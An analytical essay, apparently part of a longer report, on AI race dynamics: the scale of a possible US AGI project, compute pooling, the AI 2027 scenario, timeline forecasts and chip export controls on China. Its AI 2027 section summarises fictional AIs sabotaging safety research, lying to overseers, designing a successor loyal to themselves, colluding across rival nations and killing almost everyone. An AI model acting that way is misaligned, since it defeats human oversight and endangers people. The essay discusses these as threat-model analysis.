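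A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes a team of four people who will coordinate Washington's work on AI. They will also consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The team could grow into the headquarters of a national project, but coordinating federal agencies is a much smaller step than merging OpenAI with Google. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking for an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, so it's too early to say he was wrong.

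### How large a project could be

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that a national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 arithmetic operations (FLOP) by the end of 2027. They assumed the project would pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme did at its peak. The run would be about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's and 500 times larger than that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run at the time.

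They made the estimate in two ways. One begins with a budget of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year, which they give as the Apollo share. (It covers all of NASA, which may be why Aschenbrenner gives only 0.4% for Apollo.) The project spends this amount for three years, with 80% going on hardware. At 2025 prices, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, and this improves by 30% a year, so three years of purchases are worth 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times the first year's. The chips then run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their theoretical speed. Less precise arithmetic doubles the output:

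0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29

The other calculation starts with the chips American companies were going to buy anyway. The United States already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, and Nvidia's sales were on course to add about $230 billion a year, which would bring the total to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho say these could perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. At the speed and precision used in the first calculation, the figure is about 1.9 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline estimate.

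Berg and Ho put the project about two years ahead of the trend, in which the largest training run grows 4x a year. This estimate is slightly high. Grok 3 came out in early 2025, and at 4x a year, a 500-fold increase over its training compute would take four and a half years, until the middle of 2029. That would put the project just over a year and a half ahead.

They may also have underestimated how much electricity the project would need. They calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would use 7.4 GW, more than New York City's average use, and think the government could secure it. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act would let the government put the project's orders first. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 GW for about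 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kW each. At that rate, 27 million would need 30 GW. If newer chips needed only half as much power, the total would still be 15 GW, which would be very hard to supply at a single site by 2027. Training the model across many existing data centres would reduce the problem, because these already have power.

### Separating the money from the pooling

The two calculations give similar results partly because they involve similar amounts of money. Berg and Ho point out that $244 billion a year was roughly what American companies were already on course to spend on AI hardware. Their estimate therefore includes almost no effect from additional public money. The project gets ahead of the trend by controlling everyone's chips and using them all for one training run.

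Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5 and bring scaling forward by about a year. This is consistent with physical compute growing 4x a year, since a fourfold increase would then take 12 months and a fivefold increase 14. But if effective compute grows 12x a year, as in the earlier round figures, the same pooling would bring overall progress forward by only 7 to 8 months.

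The rest of the gain, a further factor of two to four, comes from devoting every chip to a single run for 100 days. Companies don't normally do this because they need most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments. A government might be willing to cut off the customers, but stopping the experiments would be more harmful because the project needs them to improve its algorithms.

### What public money would add now

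In 1942 no private company was building an atomic bomb, so the government had to pay for almost everything. Private spending on AI has already overtaken spending on both historical programmes. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of US GDP. Even Aschenbrenner underestimated this, forecasting about $500 billion for 2026 and $1 trillion for 2027 in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

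An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would raise this spending by about a quarter. If the leading project's compute also rose by a quarter, the project would gain about two months, assuming compute grows 4x a year. A Manhattan-sized budget would gain it one month. A project that kept all the new chips would gain more, but much of the money might just raise prices. The cost of renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight.

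A government could spend far more in a war. Aschenbrenner notes that the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP during the Second World War. But much of the money would first have to pay for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build. In the short run, the government could probably do more by speeding up permits and giving the project priority over other buyers than by spending more.

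### What pooling would add now

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, but they used many of those chips to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

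The table shows how much pooling would have added at that time, based on Epoch AI's reference total of 16 million operating H100-equivalents. The last two columns convert the gain into months of growth, first for physical compute at 4x a year and then for effective compute at 12x.

| Chips in one project | H100-equivalents (millions) | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Months of compute growth | Months of overall progress |
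|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.4 to 4 | 2.0 to 2.4 | 6 to 7 | 3 to 4 |
| Those three and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta | 5.8 to 6.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 | 11 to 12 | 6 |
| Those three and all of Google's and Meta's chips | about 9 | about 5 | 14 | 8 |

The last row is slightly too high because it double-counts the chips that Anthropic rents from Google. Pooling could still multiply the largest project's compute by 4 to 5, as Berg and Ho estimated, but only if the government also took chips from cloud customers and advertising systems.

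The supply of chips is no longer the obstacle. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would bring the total sold to about 60 million H100-equivalents by year's end. If American companies have half of them, they would already have the 27 million that Berg and Ho's project was to assemble by the end of 2027. The government would mainly need authority to take control of them.

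Companies are also pooling some computing power through commercial deals. Anthropic has agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The Department of Energy's new Genesis awards in October came to $159 million (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*), which would cover about four days of that rent at the maximum rate.

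OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. If their compute kept growing by 4x a year while the world's total grew by 3x, their combined share would double in about two and a half years, so a later project would gain less from pooling compute. If two companies of equal size held almost all the chips, merging them would only double the larger one's compute. But growth may have slowed by then, because the leading companies will have fewer chips left to take over from others, and a doubling would then save more time. It equals six months of growth when compute grows by 4x a year, and a full year when it grows by 2x.

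The effect also depends on timing. Pooling chips well before takeoff mainly makes takeoff start sooner. Merging the five leading laboratories just as AI systems take over the research could instead shorten takeoff, from a year to a little over three months in the earlier *r* = 2 example. Aschenbrenner is unsure whether the government will act a couple of years before an intelligence explosion or in the middle of one. He hopes it acts early, because securing the laboratories and merging them will take time.

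### What could hold a project back

Berg and Ho warn that work that must be done in sequence could be a bottleneck. Developers test a new method at several smaller scales before a very large run, and problems can appear at each step. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took longer to train and needed much more human effort than expected. If each tenfold increase in scale requires nine months of tests, a 500-fold increase takes about two years, even if all the chips are available from the start. One failed step would use up about half of the project's lead over the trend.

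Government delays could slow progress even more. Aschenbrenner, who wants a state project, expects the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full programme did not start until December 1941. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, thought the government's slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. If the companies' own work stalled for a similar period while officials organised the merger, the delay would outweigh the six to eight months of overall progress gained by pooling.

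Secrecy would slow the researchers too. Aschenbrenner wants strict vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and limits on leaving the project. Some of the best researchers would fail the vetting or refuse the conditions. Secrecy could slow Chinese developers even more, but only if the security works. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American laboratory and warns that a national project would be hard to secure.

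A merger would also end competition between the laboratories. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024 and its competitors followed. A single project might never have tried that approach. But competing companies repeat many of each other's experiments in secret, and a merged project could avoid this duplication. It's hard to say which effect would be larger. The laboratories also compete for customers, whose spending helps pay for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the project stopped selling its models, taxpayers would have to replace that income.

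War is the most likely reason for a government to take such a drastic step, and it could also cut off the chip supply, especially if it were fought over Taiwan. The project would then have to rely mostly on chips already in the country. Pooling them would still work, but extra money would achieve even less.

### Whether one project would be easier to slow down

A national project could also slow takeoff. Aschenbrenner points out that if the United States wants to use part of its lead for safety, separate companies first have to agree to do so. The head of a merged project could order a delay.

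The race model illustrates how much time this could provide. Suppose the leading American company is one month ahead of its nearest American competitor and three months ahead of the best Chinese one, and both followers have an enmity of 1. The leader can spend only one month on safety before the American competitor has a reason to overtake it. After a merger, the combined project can spend three months, or nine if pooling the five laboratories adds six months to the lead over China. China could shrink this lead by pooling its own companies' chips, as it does in the fictional scenario *AI 2027*.

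But a project that could pause for nine months might not. The commission wanted a programme to race for AGI, and officials who had taken over private companies to beat China would find it awkward to pause. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government would make these decisions well. The merger would also raise the largest project's share of the world's AI compute from 10–15% to about 35–45%. If its leaders chose to race, no other American developer would be close enough behind to notice the same dangers in its own systems and warn them.

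## The AI 2027 scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of a takeoff during a race between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include forecasters, policy researchers and the blogger Scott Alexander. They published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. It puts numbers on most of its steps, so readers can work out how much of the speed of its takeoff comes from rivalry, although a story can't show that rivalry will speed up a real one.

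OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose Chinese rival is DeepCent, trains a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps build the next. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. The speed-up reaches 3x in January 2027, 10x in June and about 50x in September. These figures exclude physical compute, which keeps growing at its normal rate and accounts for about half of ordinary AI progress. A 10x speed-up in algorithms therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

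### Where rivalry changes the speed

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best models are six months behind OpenBrain's. China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and by August 2027 DeepCent is using almost all of the country's AI chips. China's share of world compute has fallen to 10% by then, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined. Pooling gives DeepCent about half as much compute as OpenBrain, even though China has only a seventh as much as the American companies.

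OpenBrain grows mainly for commercial reasons. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40x between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. About 10x would come from growth in the world's stock of chips, to 100 million H100-equivalents, and 4x from the company's rising share of that stock.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model. DeepCent no longer has to train an equivalent, but it still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage because China has moved many of its chips to a heavily secured site. In August, DeepCent is two months behind, with a research speed-up of 10x compared with OpenBrain's 25x.

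OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 25 times the ordinary rate, so its two-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress. Officials on both sides fear that a small gap in AI will soon become a large military one. The White House draws up plans to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack China's. Chinese diplomats propose arms control, without success.

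In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety research, which suggests that it had been sabotaging the work. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. In October, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

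### What the committee's vote changes

The scenario splits at this vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Lead over DeepCent | Grows from two months to three | Gone by December |
| OpenBrain's share of world compute | 20% in August, with no later merger | 50% from November |
| Superintelligence arrives | December 2027 | April 2028 |
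| Who ends up in control | Misaligned AIs, which kill almost everyone in mid-2030 | A committee of 10 to 20 people |

In the *AI 2027* race ending, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and continues. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's. By November, China's leader fears both American power and misaligned AI, and offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

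In AI 2027, the lead grows by a month, but the president becomes no more willing to pause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team would have used the extra time for safety.

Both countries then let their AIs run a huge military build-up. In 2029 the countries sign a peace treaty that is really a bargain between the two AIs, which replace themselves with a joint successor. The successor inherits the AIs' goals and eventually kills almost everyone because people are in its way.

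In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share memories, brings in outside researchers and catches the model lying. It then shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English. The new model is easier to monitor but speeds up research only 20x, compared with 70x for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain has used up its two-month lead.

The slowdown nevertheless delays superintelligence by four months, twice as long as the lead. OpenBrain can delay this long largely because the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of its five main American competitors and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The remaining 20% in American hands is too scattered to pool or is needed for other critical work. At Dean's growth rate of 3.4x a year for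 the leading company, a 2.5-fold increase in compute would normally take nine months. The increase is smaller than the four- to fivefold jump Berg and Ho estimated because OpenBrain starts with a larger share.

OpenBrain now has five times DeepCent's compute, and American cyberattacks slow China's progress by 40%, so OpenBrain regains a small lead by February 2028. But in April, when some researchers beg for more time before building a system they cannot check themselves, OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is still close.

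The merger puts the only leading American AI under the control of a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to Congress and the public. If the committee keeps that power, the country will have escaped an AI takeover but will be ruled by a small group that nobody can remove.

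DeepCent, the Chinese project, also suspects that its model is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a hurried fix that fails. Its AI later betrays the Chinese government in a deal with the American one, in return for a share of the resources in space. The American slowdown therefore makes the American project safer, but the Chinese project keeps racing.

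The ten-member committee splits by the same margin in both endings, so only two members need to change sides to reverse the decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the more plausible continuation. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. They admit that this ending needs optimistic technical assumptions, and they recommend neither path. In July 2026 they published a different plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 under that plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

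### The story without China

The speed of the takeoff in *AI 2027* comes mostly from an assumed feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, with no increase in training compute. It then simulates how much sooner the milestones would arrive as AI contributed more to the research.

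| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only time to next milestone (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000x | | April 2028 |

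The second step, for example, would take humans alone 19 years. The speed-up rises from 25x to 250x during the step, and an average of 57x would shorten it to the four months in the table. Neither the human-only times nor the speed-ups depend on what China does.

On these estimates, the feedback loop compresses roughly a century of human research into about a year. The committee's choice adds four months to that year. If the loop is much weaker than Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, no amount of rivalry would produce a takeoff like the one in the story. They are very unsure, and their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

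If China had no AI industry, OpenBrain would still automate its research, because it wants to beat its American competitors and the largest part of its growth is commercial. Agent-4 would still be misaligned, because its training rewards success at tasks and cannot reliably distinguish being honest from appearing honest. Agent-4 would still try to build a successor that serves its own interests, and OpenBrain might still fail to notice.

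The committee would have more time, though. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors release models close to its January standard, so they are about six months behind. If their enmity were 1, the lead formula would allow six months of safety work instead of two. The government could also slow all of these companies by law, without negotiating a treaty. In the story, the competitors ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but OpenBrain has the president's support, which would be harder to keep without a foreign enemy.

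Without China, the government would also have less reason to merge the companies, and the army would have less reason to hand its weapons to AI. A misaligned Agent-5 would have to gain physical power through ordinary business, which might take longer and give people more chances to stop it. Rivalry in *AI 2027* therefore matters more for whether anyone stops in time and how quickly the AI gets factories and weapons than for whether the AI is dangerous, which has other causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* likewise describes the arms race as a motive for both countries to cut corners on safety.

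### Later forecasts and what has happened since

When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. A large part of the change came from expecting AI to help less before coding was fully automated.

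The press reported this as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that news articles about the revision contained substantial errors. Some of the confusion came from mixing up the most likely year and the median.

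The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The automated coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program, a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder. In August, the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines a little more.

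The August update made takeoff somewhat slower in the model, and a very fast takeoff less likely, because the model now allows for the time needed to train an AI with each new set of algorithms. Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, because it leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Halstead adds a 25% chance that unforeseen delays prevent a takeoff shorter than six months. All these forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out treaties and wars.

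The same update found that AI had progressed at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group had published no newer forecast by late November, so these figures predate METR's findings about Anthropic. The algorithmic speed-up that Cotra derived from those findings is close to OpenBrain's in January 2027. The match is rough because the scenario measures OpenBrain's speed-up against a company that doesn't use AI, not against OpenBrain's own earlier pace.

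Chip supply has grown faster than the scenario assumed. Dean expected a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's growth estimate implies total sales of about 60 million by then. Some of those chips won't be running yet, but the difference is large.

The scenario's clearest miss is the Chinese crash programme in its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", which the AI Futures Project concedes does not seem to have happened. The group still considers its estimates of China's share of compute (12%) reasonable and of China's lag (six months) roughly correct. The August post measures the lag at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forum copy, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives four months, but adds that a lag that short would mean China already had a match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which seemed false.

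The technology has therefore stayed fairly close to the scenario's schedule without a Chinese national project. This is modest evidence that commercial competition is enough to bring AI close to takeoff. We can infer little from it about how governments would behave during a takeoff.

### The dispute over Chinese chips

Many readers objected that *AI 2027* underestimates China, which has strong AI companies, plenty of electricity and far more science graduates than the United States. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that compute matters more than any of these. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on chips as American ones and paying perhaps 60% more for the same compute.

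China stays close in the scenario only because it pools its chips better. According to the reply, DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's compute and OpenAI has 5–10%. A Chinese national project could gather 10%, while the leading American company might grow to 15–20%. The reply puts the resulting lag at three to six months through 2028. This doesn't quite match the scenario, where DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain at the crucial vote and, in the slowdown ending, has caught up two months later.

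The argument about talent is less convincing. The AI Futures Project estimates that making the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with every worker as good as the best human researchers, would speed up progress only 25 times. It concludes that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent would make little difference. But if progress rises with a fixed power of labour, the same figures imply that four times the talent makes research 1.9 times as fast, which would matter a great deal before takeoff. The number of human researchers matters much less once millions of AI researchers are at work, so the argument is stronger for the period the scenario mainly covers.

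The argument about chips depends on when takeoff happens. Huawei's best chips relied on wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was well behind TSMC. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if export controls were weakly enforced, but that this might take until the late 2030s if they were strictly enforced.

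It accepts that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. This is a large concession given the group's uncertainty about timing. In August 2026, Halstead put only a 60% chance on an automated coder by January 2030.

Chinese toolmakers may also be moving faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its June 2026 paper, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, predicted, according to Slashdot, that China would not make immersion machines, the most capable of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Stratfor's *China* (2026) relayed a report the following month that Chinese companies had already begun producing them.

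That doesn't yet refute the forecast. The new machines perform worse than ASML's, still need some Japanese parts, and could take many months to qualify for use in factories. EUV is further off. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing wants chips from its own EUV machine by 2028, but that people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. If takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028, these machines will probably come too late to close the gap in compute. If it begins several years later, the scenario's assumption that China has only a tenth of the world's compute could be badly wrong.

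## US chip export controls and the separation of two AI industries

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese project stays behind mainly because it has about a tenth of the world's compute. Export controls are the US government's main tool for keeping real Chinese developers behind in compute. Companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China. Unlike a crash programme, which nobody has started, the controls have been in place for four years, so there is evidence of their effects.

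### From selling chips to renting them out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, introduced the controls in October 2022. They stopped Nvidia from selling China its best AI chips, including the H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links to other chips to stay within the limits. BIS extended the controls to the H800 in October 2023. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the new rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market, the H20.

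The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, Nvidia could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers, and could not use factory capacity that those customers needed. Few sales followed at first. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero.

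Chinese companies could still rent computing time on chips they couldn't buy. A Malaysian or Singaporean company would buy the chips, put them in a data centre and sell the time to a developer in Beijing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of one such arrangement, in which a company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese technology group Alibaba.

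A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres that already do so must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. It also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American, because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to end up in Chinese hands.

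Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run, which produced a leading Chinese model of late 2024, in a little over four months. A run the size of GPT-5's would take about seven years. The threshold covers a single data centre or several linked ones, so a developer may still be able to rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would help with experiments more than with a large training run.

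### The gap in compute

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The figure comes from tracking chip purchases, so it measures ownership, not use, and some of those chips may have been running workloads for Chinese companies.

Most of China's own AI chips are Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, measured by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's exports and warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. Park reports in *The Great Decoupling* that the brokerage Bernstein projects Huawei will have about half of the Chinese market in 2026, while Nvidia's share will fall from 39% in 2024 to 8%. Huawei has taken a large share of a market where the controls have limited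 supply, which is a much smaller achievement than replacing Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip's processor. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease as Chinese memory production grows towards 2030.

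Earlier production figures made Huawei look more self-sufficient than it was. According to The Decoder, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But Huawei had got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC in Taiwan. The Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips, more than both years' shipments combined. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. It expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to have enough capacity to take over by then, which would leave memory as the main limit on production.

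Evasion of the export controls has mattered a great deal. For two years, a large share of China's seemingly domestic chips used Taiwanese silicon that the controls should have stopped. Evasion still didn't bring China close to parity. Even if every Ascend chip shipped in 2025 had matched an H100, they would have made up only about 6% of the roughly 13 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers sold that year.

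### The gap in months

The capability gap is much smaller than the compute gap, and much harder to measure. Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the two countries' models and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models in April 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated each model's ability and each benchmark task's difficulty together, as one might for students and exam questions. V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro's performance was similar to that of models only two months old.

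Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's set, V4 scored 96%, the same as the best American model, GPT-5.5. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can't train for questions it hasn't seen, so the private tests are better evidence. CAISI belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

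Britain's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in cybersecurity, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The leading Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, produced the widest disagreement. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who took the model as proof that China had caught up. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

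The lag also depends on which American model one compares with. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models are released at intervals and rarely have equal scores, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through them all. DeepSeek-R1, for example, a reasoning model released in January 2025, scored 139 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 137 four months earlier, and its o1 had scored 143 one month earlier. R1 was therefore four months behind o1-mini and one month behind o1, and the smaller figure better supports a claim that it had caught up.

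Percentage gaps are even less useful, because they can't be converted into time and a 3% difference on a test that both models nearly ace may hide a large difference in ability. Published figures also conflict. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record in October. But according to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in March and described it as "effectively closed".

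Most of these measures show that the gap narrowed in 2026, which may partly reflect faster progress at the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months and 8 points. Between September 2024 and the end of 2025, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The gap in points has hardly changed since the end of 2025, when the best Chinese models were about 9 points behind the best American one, but the time it represents has fallen by almost half. Mowshowitz makes the same observation about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

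### What DeepSeek showed about the controls

When DeepSeek released R1, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Some thought they were futile, because DeepSeek had matched American models with few chips. Others thought they had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Some are uncertain, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

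| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145 |

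R1 was indeed efficient to train. It equalled Grok 3 with about a ninetieth of the training compute. That comparison overstates R1's efficiency, because R1 is a reasoning model and uses more compute to answer each question. But R1 also came within three points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason too, with an eighth of the training compute.

DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 export limits. Its success is good evidence that those limits were badly drawn, but it doesn't show that export controls are futile. It is weak evidence about the stricter rules of 2023, because export controls reduce the flow of new chips, and a developer can keep using the chips it already owns for a few years.

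Training a single model also takes less compute than the rest of a developer's work. The figures in the table leave out the experiments DeepSeek ran to learn how to train V3, and the chips needed to serve millions of users. They are even less informative about takeoff, when a developer would use its chips to run AI researchers. If AI does all the research, a country with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many researchers and experiments. In the simple *r* = 2 model from earlier, its takeoff would last ten years instead of one, unless it stole or copied the leader's work.

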